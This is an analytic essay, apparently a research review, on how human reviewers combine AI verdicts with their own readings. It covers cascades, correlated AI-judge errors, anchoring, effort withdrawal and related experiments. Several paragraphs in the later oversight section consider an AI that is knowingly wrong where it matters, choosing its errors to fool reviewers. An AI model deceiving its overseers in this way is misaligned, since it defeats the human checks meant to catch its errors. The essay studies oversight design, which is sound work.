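In the running example, a reading has a weight of 0.85, so each additional reviewer adds 0.85 to the excess, without limit. Ten agreeing reviewers appear to give log-odds of 8.47, or odds of about 4,800 to 1, but the true odds are 9 to 1. The naive observer expects two errors in 10,000 such cases, but there are 1,000. If the observer also counts the AI's verdict as an eleventh independent source, the apparent odds rise to about 43,000 to 1.

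The same problem arises in a milder form when AI systems judge one another's output. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose between pairs of responses and measured how correlated the judges' errors were. They convert this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If ten reviewers all copy the same verdict, their errors have a correlation of 1, and the formula gives one judge.

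Overcounting of this kind can change conclusions. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of responses was better than another in two ways, treating either each vote or each pair of responses as one observation. In up to 28% of comparisons, they found a significant difference only when they counted votes separately.

An overseer who suspects copying can give agreement less weight. If half of the reviewers copy and half read independently, and the overseer can't tell which is which, one reviewer's agreement raises the probability that the AI is right from 90% to 92%. Disagreement is as informative as before, because reviewers who copy never disagree. But the overseer sees only half as many disagreements, 170 cases containing 35 AI errors instead of 340 containing 70.

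### Several reviewers, one verdict

Many people often see the same verdict, as when a platform shows one credibility label to every user, or a case passes along a line of reviewers who can also see the earlier reports. Lu and colleagues model this by keeping a running total, in log-odds, of the evidence everyone can see, which combines the AI's verdict with whatever the earlier reports reveal. Each reviewer compares this total with their own reading, which has a weight of 0.85. While the total is between −0.85 and 0.85, each reviewer follows their own reading, and their report moves the total by 0.85. Once the total reaches either limit, every reviewer follows it instead of their own reading, and it stops changing.

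The AI's verdict sets the starting total in this process and adds nothing to it afterwards. If the AI is at least as accurate as the reviewers, the total starts at or beyond the limit, and every reviewer copies the verdict. The final consensus is then right exactly when the AI was right.

With an AI that is right only 60% of the time, a "safe" verdict puts the total at 0.41. If the first reviewer agrees, the total rises to 1.25 and everyone else records "safe", whatever their own reading. If the first reviewer dissents, it falls to −0.44, and the second reviewer still goes by their own reading. If the second reviewer also dissents, the total falls to −1.29 and everyone after them records "unsafe". If the second reviewer agrees with the AI instead, the total returns to 0.41 and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first.

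The chance of a correct consensus follows from this. Suppose the AI is right, and call the chance u. With probability q the first reviewer agrees and the matter is settled. With probability (1 − q)q the first reviewer dissents, the next one agrees, and the process starts again. Therefore

u = q + (1 − q)q·u, which gives u = q/(1 − q + q²).

For reviewers who are right 70% of the time, this is 88.6%. If the AI is wrong, overturning its verdict takes two correct readings in a row, and by the same reasoning the chance of that happening is q²/(1 − q + q²), or 62.0%. Lu and colleagues call this a trade-off between preserving correct verdicts and correcting wrong ones. Neither percentage depends on how accurate the AI is, as long as the reviewers believe it is less accurate than they are.

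Even here, on average only about 1.6 human readings enter the record after a correct verdict and 2.2 after a wrong one, however many reviewers there are.

A more accurate AI can therefore make the group less accurate. When the AI's accuracy rises from 69% to 71%, the consensus goes from being right in 80% of cases to 71%, because every reviewer now copies the AI. That is less than the 75% that people deciding one after another reach in the classic model without AI. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the same effect for public announcements in their 2021 survey. An early announcement that is only slightly more accurate than a private signal leads everyone to disregard their own information, and the average decision gets worse.

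An AI that is right 90% of the time avoids this problem. For reviewers who are right 70% of the time, Lu and colleagues put the break-even point at an AI accuracy of 84.5%. Above that, a group that copies the AI makes fewer errors than one that treats its verdict as weak evidence. The break-even point rises if leaving a wrong verdict in place does more harm than overturning a correct one. With the 90% AI, copying is no longer best once the first mistake does more than 1.65 times as much harm as the second, a ratio that a team looking for dangerous answers could easily exceed.

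But both arrangements waste most of the readings. Suppose instead that ten reviewers read the case blind, and the overseer adds up their readings and the verdict. The verdict counts as much as 2.6 readings, so at least seven of the ten reviewers must disagree with it to overturn it.

| Arrangement | Correct verdicts kept | Wrong verdicts corrected | Overall accuracy with a 90% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
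| Everyone copies the verdict | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Reviewers treat the verdict as weaker than their own reading, and see earlier reports | 88.6% | 62.0% | 85.9% |
| Ten blind readings, combined with the verdict | 98.9% | 65.0% | 95.5% |

The blind readings beat weak reliance in every column, and give up about one correct verdict in a hundred compared with copying. So the trade-off comes largely from how the reports are collected. (Lu and colleagues simulate ways round it that keep the AI visible, such as giving different users different AI signals.)

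All these percentages rest on the assumption that reviewers misread cases independently. Lu and colleagues fit their model to an experiment in which the average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression. Some groups in that experiment turned against the AI whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the same stories misled people in the same way. Ten reviewers who share a misconception would correct fewer errors than the table implies, and might overturn more correct verdicts.

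### Why ask a weaker judge at all?

Replacing a 70% reviewer who adds so little with a second AI may help less than an overseer expects, because AI systems tend to err on the same cases. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies as judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

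Choosing a different supplier may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more correlation between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Changing the type of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that large language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, which is a cheaper, faster kind of judge. Unstated grading conventions may explain some of those errors.

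A person's errors overlap less with an AI model's than a second model's do. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the error correlation was 0.41 between humans and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On held-out items, choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have given 74.9% accuracy. Choosing perfectly between a human's answer and one model's would have given 78–79%, even though the humans were no more accurate than the models.

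Independent evidence can also come from other AI models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely downloadable ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Small models also cost far less than a person. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone, so the extra information did not produce the best decisions under majority voting.

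A stronger reason to want human reviewers is that some cases are unfamiliar. Reviewers trust an AI because of its record on past cases. If the AI is right only half the time on a new kind of question, reviewers who keep copying it will also be right half the time, and the file will show perfect agreement. Blind readings would disagree with the AI in 50% of these cases instead of the usual 34%. That increase would warn the overseer even if the reviewers were guessing.

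Some questions are also about what people want. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about human preferences, and argue that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. A reviewer who judges whether a reply is manipulative helps set the standard as well as applying it. If the reviewer copies the AI's verdict, the AI's guess about what people object to is recorded as what they actually object to, and may then be used in training. This argument applies only to questions of preference, not to factual ones such as whether two chemicals react.

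The AI may also be untrustworthy. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although the system knows they are wrong. High average accuracy is little reassurance, because such a system could be right in every routine case and wrong only where it matters. A reviewer who copies the AI's verdict will pass all of these errors. Jain and colleagues add that people can sabotage a review too, but that institutions have long experience of guarding against it.

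This is a good reason to want some evidence that the AI has not shaped, but a weaker reason to expect an unaided reviewer to catch the deception. An AI that chose its errors to fool people would lower the correction rate even for blind readings. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability widens, and they plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

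The value of independent readings has to be weighed against the cost of human time. In the running example, finding 70 errors takes 1,000 blind readings and 340 adjudications. Adjudicating random cases would find the same number of errors in 700 adjudications, so blind readings save money only if each costs less than 36% of an adjudication. With a correction rate of 37%, closer to what Shi and colleagues measured, each would have to cost less than 10% of an adjudication. A copied report isn't worth paying for because it finds no errors. An overseer who can't get independent readings would do better to drop the review and spend the money on adjudicating random cases.

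Human review is more efficient when it is limited to the cases where the AI is least confident. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those 280, the majority vote of unaided human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human answers for those sentences alone raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, although the team picked the confidence cutoff on the same data, which may overstate the gain. At the study's average pace and number of ratings per sentence, rating the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours, or roughly two hours for each error removed, compared with about 420 hours for the whole set.

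Using fewer human answers leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences for which this method uses no human answer. An AI that was wrong on purpose would presumably be wrong with high confidence. The overseer would have at least some chance of finding this out if people read a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the AI's verdict and an adjudicator settled the disputes.

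## Does the reviewer still form a reading after seeing the verdict?

So far we have assumed that the reviewer forms a private reading of each case, whether or not they record it. But seeing the AI's verdict first can change how the reviewer sees the case, or remove their reason to look closely. The overseer may then have no independent reading to recover.

### Three routes to the same click

The checking system marked the chatbot's answer about household chemicals "safe". Suppose a reviewer who hadn't seen that verdict would have found the answer worrying, but a reviewer who sees the verdict first records "safe". This could happen in three ways.

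In an information cascade, the reviewer reads the answer, finds it worrying and records "safe" anyway, because the AI is usually right. If the overseer asked "What did you see yourself?", the reviewer would say that the answer's second step looked dangerous. The reviewer still has a private reading, so the overseer can recover it by asking a different question. The form could have a separate box for the reviewer's own reading, or ask for a probability.

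In anchoring, the reviewer also reads the answer but, having seen "safe", interprets the second step as a harmless cleaning tip. They would sincerely say the answer looked fine. No question can recover a reading uninfluenced by the verdict, because the reviewer never formed one. The remedy is for the reviewer to read the case and record a report before seeing the verdict.

In effort withdrawal, the reviewer skims the answer or doesn't read it. If asked what they thought of it, they may say it seemed fine rather than admit they didn't really look. This reviewer needs a reason to look, such as knowing that the overseer plants errors among the verdicts. Hiding the verdict also helps if seeing it was why they stopped looking. It won't help much if they expect nearly every answer to be safe, or if they know they can revise their report once the verdict appears.

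A cascade can also lead reviewers to stop making an effort. In the classic model, people receive private signals without effort, but a real review takes time. Without a verdict, looking raises the accuracy of the reviewer in the running example from 50% to 70%. With the verdict, they would record the AI's answer whatever they found, so their accuracy is 90% whether they look or not. A reviewer who cares only about the label therefore has no reason to spend even a few seconds reading. If an overseer later asks what such a reviewer saw, the reviewer may have nothing to report.

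### When looking has a price

Economists study this kind of choice under the name "rational inattention". A person starts with a belief, chooses how closely to look, spends effort to get the information and then acts. Economists usually assume that this effort is proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty, which can be measured in bits, so a glance takes little effort, a look that would settle the matter takes a lot, and not looking takes none.

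Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, add AI advice at the start of this process. The person sees the advice without any effort, updates their belief correctly and then decides what else to find out, weighing the quality of the final decision against the effort of looking. Chen and colleagues judge the result only by the quality of the final decision, because an employer can usually see the decision but not the effort behind it.

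Their formula is simple when there are two labels and both mistakes are equally bad. Let w be the value of a correct answer and λ the price of information. A reviewer who starts at even odds looks until their confidence in one label reaches

e^(w/λ) / (1 + e^(w/λ)).

For the reviewer in the running example this is 70%, so w/λ is ln(7/3), or 0.85. If a verdict leaves them less than 70% sure, they look until they are 70% sure of one label or the other. Otherwise, they don't look. Their expected accuracy is therefore 70% or the AI's accuracy, whichever is higher.

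So a reviewer who first sees a verdict that is right 90% of the time never starts their own review. Only evidence stronger than nine to one against the verdict would change their mind, and looking for it takes more effort than it is worth. The threshold is the same as in the copying condition, since the reviewer stops looking once the AI is more accurate than they would be alone. But here the reviewer never forms a reading, so the overseer loses the reading as well as the report of it.

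The reviewer's decisions can stay just as good while their reports become less informative. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the reviewer is right 70% of the time with or without it. But with the AI, the reviewer looks less closely and gathers 0.090 bits of information instead of 0.119. An overseer who already had the verdict would have learned 0.114 bits from a blind reading, so they learn about a fifth less from this one. With the 90% AI, accuracy rises by 20 points, and what the overseer learns from the review falls from 0.044 bits to nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about generative AI, that people's decisions can improve even as they put in less effort, because they no longer need that effort to decide well.

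Higher stakes give the reviewer a reason to look. In the running example, a correct answer would have to be worth 2.6 times as much before the reviewer looked at cases with a 90% verdict. If only missed hazards become more serious, the reviewer starts to look after a "safe" verdict once a miss is about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. At three times as bad, they catch 58% of the hazards that the AI passed and wrongly flag about 4.5% of the safe answers. A reviewer with a fixed yes-or-no reading would still copy the verdict at that ratio, but in the theory, reviewers can choose how to look, including a way that rarely raises an alarm but is usually right when it does. Few real reviewers have that much control, so these figures are probably optimistic.

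*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search that takes time. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, and if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, each draft is worth about 12 minutes of checking. With the same 10% error rate, checking would not be worthwhile if a missed error took up less than an hour. A missed error often takes up someone else's time, and a reviewer who ignores that will stop checking much too early.

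AI advice can also make people look more closely. If only 1% of answers are unsafe and both mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer in the running example would never look without the AI's advice, because they are already 99% sure that each answer is safe. An alarm from a 98% accurate AI raises the chance that the answer is unsafe to 33%, which leaves enough doubt to make looking worthwhile. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) found more generally that even highly accurate machine input can increase effort, and that this happens when people are most constrained, for example by time pressure.

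### A verdict that stops a useful check

Chen and colleagues prove that with two possible states, such as "safe" and "unsafe", AI advice never lowers the expected quality of the final decision. This holds for any set of actions and payoffs, and for a broad family of information costs. It extends a result for two actions and equal stakes from *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024). In the running example, it holds because the reviewer stops looking only when the verdict has already made them at least as sure as looking would have.

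With three or more states, this protection can fail. In Chen and colleagues' example, a physician decides whether to treat patients who may be mildly ill, severely ill or in a group that the treatment harms. The physician can run tests first, at a cost. The AI identifies every severely ill patient without error but can't tell the other two groups apart. For 1,000 patients, the results are as follows:

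| Patient's true state | Number of patients | Value of treating one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severely ill | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |
| Total value of treatment | | | 364 | 300 |

Without the AI, testing is worthwhile largely because a patient might be severely ill. The same tests also help separate mildly ill patients from those whom treatment would harm. Once the AI picks out the severe cases, treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, so treating them all would be a mistake. Testing them costs more than the modest benefit of treating the mild cases, so the physician stops testing and treats none of them.

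With the AI, the value of the physician's decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient, even though the advice is never wrong and the physician uses it correctly. The cost of testing falls from 0.244 to zero, so the physician is better off net of that cost (0.300 against 0.120) and has no reason to complain, but a hospital that looks only at patients' outcomes is worse off.

The loss depends on the kind of decision. If the reviewer only has to name the correct label, and the effort of gathering information is modelled in the usual way, AI advice can't lower decision quality unless there are at least four labels. This holds even if some labels matter more than others. In an example with three urgent categories and one routine category, advice draws the reviewer's attention towards the routine one, and the value of the decisions falls by 0.6%.

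A reviewer who only chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" therefore avoids this loss. But many reviewers do more. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers for danger may also notice and correct false ones. If an AI reliably catches the dangerous answers, the reviewer may stop reading and miss the false ones. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits of AI advice record follow-up tests and searches as well as final decisions.

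The two-state result also assumes that people know how accurate the AI is. A reviewer who overrates it may stop looking too soon and do worse than they would alone. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told them that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of its actual rate, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. This supports the logic of the model, but people may respond less sharply to a stated error rate.

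### Pathologists who moved towards the AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

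The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Their estimates also moved towards the AI's. For a given first estimate, an AI prediction 10 points higher was associated with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's prediction was 0.48, compared with 0.41 without it, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate was 0.50, compared with 0.57.

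The team also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side without the AI switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one, also matching the AI. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without.

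Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight on the AI's prediction as anchoring. The experts' reports ended up closer to the AI's, but the experts may not have seen the tissue differently. An expert who still saw 20% tumour cells and averaged this with the AI's 40% would have entered 30%, and so would an expert whose perception had shifted to 30%. Averaging two imperfect estimates is often sensible. To separate the two explanations, the team would at least have needed to ask for the expert's own current reading as well as a final answer, and an anchored expert might have given the same number for both.

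Another problem is that the experts did not read the images a second time without AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, so some would have changed after two weeks anyway. If an expert's first estimate was too high by chance, a fresh one would tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to any reasonably accurate AI prediction. The analysis would then give the AI some weight even if the expert had ignored it. Chance could also explain some of the 38 harmful switches, especially for images near the 25% threshold. A control group that read the images twice without AI would show how much of the change to subtract.

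The countdown result also leaves the question open. Experts working alone were less accurate under time pressure, so those with the AI had good reason to rely more on its prediction and less on their own reading. But anchoring could produce the same shift. And because the experimenters set the time limit, the result doesn't show whether people choose to spend less time looking when an AI is available.

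### When disagreeing takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, one at a time, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

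Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected an AI suggestion, while the others only had to click. Those who had to type accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for personal characteristics and time spent. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that the participants who had to type were letting more of the AI's errors through.

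Having to type makes it more work to report an error, but no harder to check whether the suggestion is right. Some participants may therefore have seen an error and clicked "correct" anyway. They would have formed their own reading and kept it to themselves, as people do in a cascade, but to save effort rather than because they trusted the AI. Others may have read less closely because they expected the extra work. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It can't identify anchoring either, because every participant saw a suggestion, so there were no blind readings for comparison.

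Beck and colleagues also tested whether a financial incentive would get people to look. They offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small and most people could expect not to win it, so a stronger incentive might still work.

Participants may have been limited more by ability than by effort. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Looking harder won't help reviewers find errors they can't recognise, whatever their incentive and whenever they see the verdict.

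Among the participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of its wrong suggestions. They may have looked less closely, or looked just as closely but given the AI more weight.

### Do people actually look less?

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations. Recruiters were more likely to leave the work to the algorithm when its advice was better, as theory would predict if attention takes effort.

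Effort is hard to measure, however, and time is an imperfect substitute. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 1,237 people doing simple cognitive tasks, participants took as long with AI as without it but reported less effort. The screen times in Beck and colleagues' experiment are hard to interpret for the same reason. People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, which could mean they read every table carefully or gave each one the same routine glance.

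In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, and again at least two weeks later without the boxes. On the 96 images where a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists found the nodule sooner with the box, but they looked at the image for 4.9 seconds longer overall and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

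This is the opposite of effort withdrawal, but all three radiologists saw the boxes in the first session, so practice may have made them faster in the second. Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions but covered less of the breast, and their accuracy improved too.

The 12 images that contained a nodule but had no box, which amounts to a false "safe" verdict, matter more for oversight. One radiologist found eight of these nodules without AI support but only two with it. The other two radiologists found slightly more with it (eight instead of seven, and seven instead of five). The main gaze analysis excludes these images, so it can't show whether the first radiologist searched less or saw the nodules and dismissed them.

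Less effort also doesn't necessarily make a reading much worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people judged statements with and without an AI's probability estimate. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the precision of their own evidence fell only slightly. Perhaps the effort they saved was the least useful. The researchers compared judgments made with and without the AI to estimate separately how good people's own evidence was and how much weight they gave it. This required assuming that seeing the AI's estimate affects people's evidence only through effort, which rules out anchoring from the start.

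## Do people copy the AI or hold to their own view?

The reviewer in the running example, who is right 70% of the time, should repeat every verdict of an AI that is right 90% of the time. We can't tell from a review file whether real people do this, because a reviewer whose report matches the AI's verdict may have copied it or reached the same conclusion independently. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter gives each person their private evidence and so knows when someone goes against it.

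### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a game. Participants took turns announcing which of two urns they thought was in use, and the experimenters paid those who guessed correctly. Before guessing, each participant privately saw a ball drawn from the urn. Later participants knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. If the first guesses agreed, later participants' best strategy was to repeat them, whatever ball they had seen. Cascades formed in most of the periods in which this situation arose.

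A run of identical guesses is weak evidence of copying, because many of the people in it drew a ball that agreed with the others. A sharper test is what people do when their own signal conflicts with stronger evidence from everything else they know. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, and estimated from the results which choice paid best in each situation. When it paid to follow others against their own signal, participants did so less than half the time. An earlier version of the paper reported that they earned 53% of what was possible in these situations, little better than guessing.

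The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would do so at any odds above 1 to 1.

A reviewer who needs odds of 2 to 1 before abandoning their own reading would still copy the AI in the running example, where the odds favor the AI by 3.9 to 1 when the two disagree. The requirement matters when the AI is less accurate. A rational reviewer who is right 70% of the time starts copying once the AI is more than 70% accurate, but an equally accurate reviewer who needs odds of 2 to 1 doesn't start until the AI is 82% accurate.

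The size of the effect is in dispute. In a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) objected that its payoff estimates relied on estimated prior odds and signal accuracy, although the participants knew the true values. Errors in those estimates can make sensible choices look irrational. In the published comment (2013), using an improved measure, they still found that people departed from rational expectations, but significantly less than Weizsäcker had reported.

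People may also treat their own evidence differently depending on whether it agrees with what they have already heard. In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) asked participants to take turns predicting the value of a good. The second person predicted it twice, first after seeing the first person's prediction and again after receiving a private signal. They gave the signal the weight that Bayes' rule requires if it confirmed their own first prediction, but more weight than that if it contradicted it.

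De Filippis and colleagues explain this with a rule that generalises "maximum likelihood updating", in which a person considers several theories and keeps the one that best fits what they have seen. Suppose a reviewer thinks an AI is either 90% or 60% accurate, and finds both equally plausible. The reviewer's own reading, which is right 70% of the time, would conflict with the verdict in 34% of cases if the AI were 90% accurate and in 46% if it were 60% accurate. After a conflict, a reviewer who keeps only the better-fitting theory treats the AI as 60% accurate, gives the verdict a 39% chance of being right, and dissents. A Bayesian reviewer would weigh both theories, give the verdict a 56% chance, and copy it. After an agreement, the reviewer who keeps only one theory settles on 90%, so they doubt the AI only when it disagrees with them.

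These participants saw the other person's prediction first, as a reviewer does in AI-first review, and still leaned towards their own evidence. But their evidence was the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, which takes no effort to see and doesn't depend on what anyone else has guessed. The experiments therefore measure how people weigh evidence they already have, not anchoring or effort withdrawal.

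### News readers with an AI label

Lu and colleagues compared their cascade model with 480 sequences of judgements from an earlier experiment. In each sequence, 11 people decided one after another whether the same news story was real or fake. Each person recorded an initial judgement, saw the final judgements of the people before them, and then gave their own final judgement.

The experiment had three arms of 160 sequences each, all using the same 40 stories. One arm had no AI. In the AI-first arm, people saw the AI's verdict before making their initial judgement. In the AI-after arm, they saw it afterwards, together with the earlier people's judgements.

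The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions, measured in a pilot study, were right about 51.5% of the time. In log-odds, one AI verdict carried as much evidence as about 18 such impressions. Anyone who knew these figures and wanted to be right should have copied the AI, so all 11 final judgements in every sequence should have matched it.

The first person's final judgement matched the AI's verdict in about 65% of sequences in both AI arms. Impressions were so close to chance that someone who ignored the AI would have matched it about 51% of the time. All 11 people matched it in 4% of AI-first sequences and 12% of AI-after sequences. The majority was right in about 62% of sequences across the two AI arms, so the groups would have done better to follow the AI.

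To estimate what people did instead, Lu and colleagues fitted a formula in which the chance of a final judgement of "real" depends on

(AI weight × AI verdict) + (peer weight × net earlier judgements) + (own weight × initial judgement).

The AI's verdict and the initial judgement each count as +1 for "real" and −1 for "fake". Net earlier judgements are the number of earlier "real" judgements minus the number of "fake" ones. Only the ratios between the weights have a clear meaning, because larger weights with more random choices would produce the same data.

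In the AI-after arm, the AI's verdict had 0.49 times the weight of a person's own impression (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). Each earlier judgement, net of opposing ones, had 0.15 times the weight. By these estimates, a person who disagreed with the AI would switch to its verdict if at least four more of the earlier people had agreed with it than disagreed. In the arm without AI, each net earlier judgement had 0.12 times the weight of an impression, so changing someone's mind would have taken an opposing majority with a margin of nine.

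A ratio of 0.49 could mean that people distrusted the AI or that they overrated themselves. Someone who believes their own impressions are right 70% of the time, and gives the AI's verdict 0.49 times as much weight, treats the AI as about 60% accurate. Few people would guess that their impressions of news stories are little better than a coin toss, so overconfidence probably explains much of the gap.

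Participants also varied widely around the average. When Lu and colleagues sorted those in the AI-after arm into types, about 46% gave the AI roughly 0.3 times the weight of their own impression. About 20% gave it 1.8 times the weight, so they would tend to copy its verdict even without seeing anyone else's judgement. The other 34% did not clearly fit either type. In the arm without AI, no type gave a single earlier person's judgement as much weight as their own.

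### Why the AI-first arm has no clean private reading

The 0.49 and the 20% both come from the AI-after arm because only people in that arm recorded an impression before they saw the AI's verdict. In the AI-first arm, the "initial" judgement already includes any effect of the verdict.

Suppose the AI's verdict on a story is "real". One reader would have thought the story was fake, but sees the verdict and records "real" as both their initial and final judgement. Another reader finds the story convincing and records the same two answers. If an analyst treats the initial judgement as the reader's own evidence, both readers seem to have followed their own impression, and the analyst counts some of the AI's influence as the reader's independence. If everyone copied the verdict from the start, every initial judgement would match the verdict, and no statistical method could separate the two.

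Lu and colleagues compared the two arms without the initial judgement. One AI verdict had as much weight as 6.1 net earlier judgements in the AI-first arm and 3.5 in the AI-after arm. The researchers conclude that people anchor more strongly on a verdict they see first.

The evidence that people rely more on the AI when they see its verdict first is weaker than the two ratios imply. An AI verdict can count for more peer judgements because people rely more on the AI or because they rely less on their peers. The fitted weight on the AI was only slightly higher in the AI-first arm than in the AI-after arm (0.47 against 0.42), while the weight on peers was much lower (1.41 against 2.18). These comparisons are rough, since people in one arm may have chosen more randomly. But the first person in each sequence had no peers to consider, and these people matched the AI's verdict 64% of the time in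 the AI-first arm and 65% in the AI-after arm. In this experiment, seeing the verdict earlier did not make people's final judgements agree with it more often, though it may have made people less responsive to one another.

### Radiologists who discounted the AI

People who judge news with near-chance accuracy are poor stand-ins for professional reviewers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions were based on the X-ray alone. For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The team compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists,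 because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

Each of the experiment's three designs makes up for a weakness in another:

| Radiologists | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions | Nobody reads the same patient with and without AI |
| 33 | Read 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember an earlier AI prediction |
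| 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | A second look might change the answer by itself |

In the second design, radiologists moved towards an AI prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it in an earlier session, so memory does not seem to have been a problem.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their probability estimates were 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI than without it, so there was no sign that they were making less effort. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

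The average effect was nearly zero because gains and losses offset each other. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. Overall, 48% of radiologists did better with AI than without.

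Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

log-odds reported = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

This formula is Bayes' rule if b and d are both 1 and the first term counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence. In the best-fitting version, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, meaning radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight and their own nearly full weight.

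With these weights, the verdict in the running example would count for 0.57 instead of 2.20, and a conflicting private reading would count for 0.75. The reviewer would put the chance that the answer is safe at 46% and, if forced to choose, would record "unsafe". The reviewer would copy the AI only if it were right at least about 95% of the time.

Underweighting the AI can't explain why it sometimes did harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight never does worse with it, because each adjustment goes in the right direction, just not far enough. The radiologists must have been making another mistake.

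The radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. Radiologists working alone tended to give higher probabilities where the AI did, both among patients with a condition and among those without it. Versions of the model in which radiologists allow for this overlap fit their answers much worse than versions in which they ignore it.

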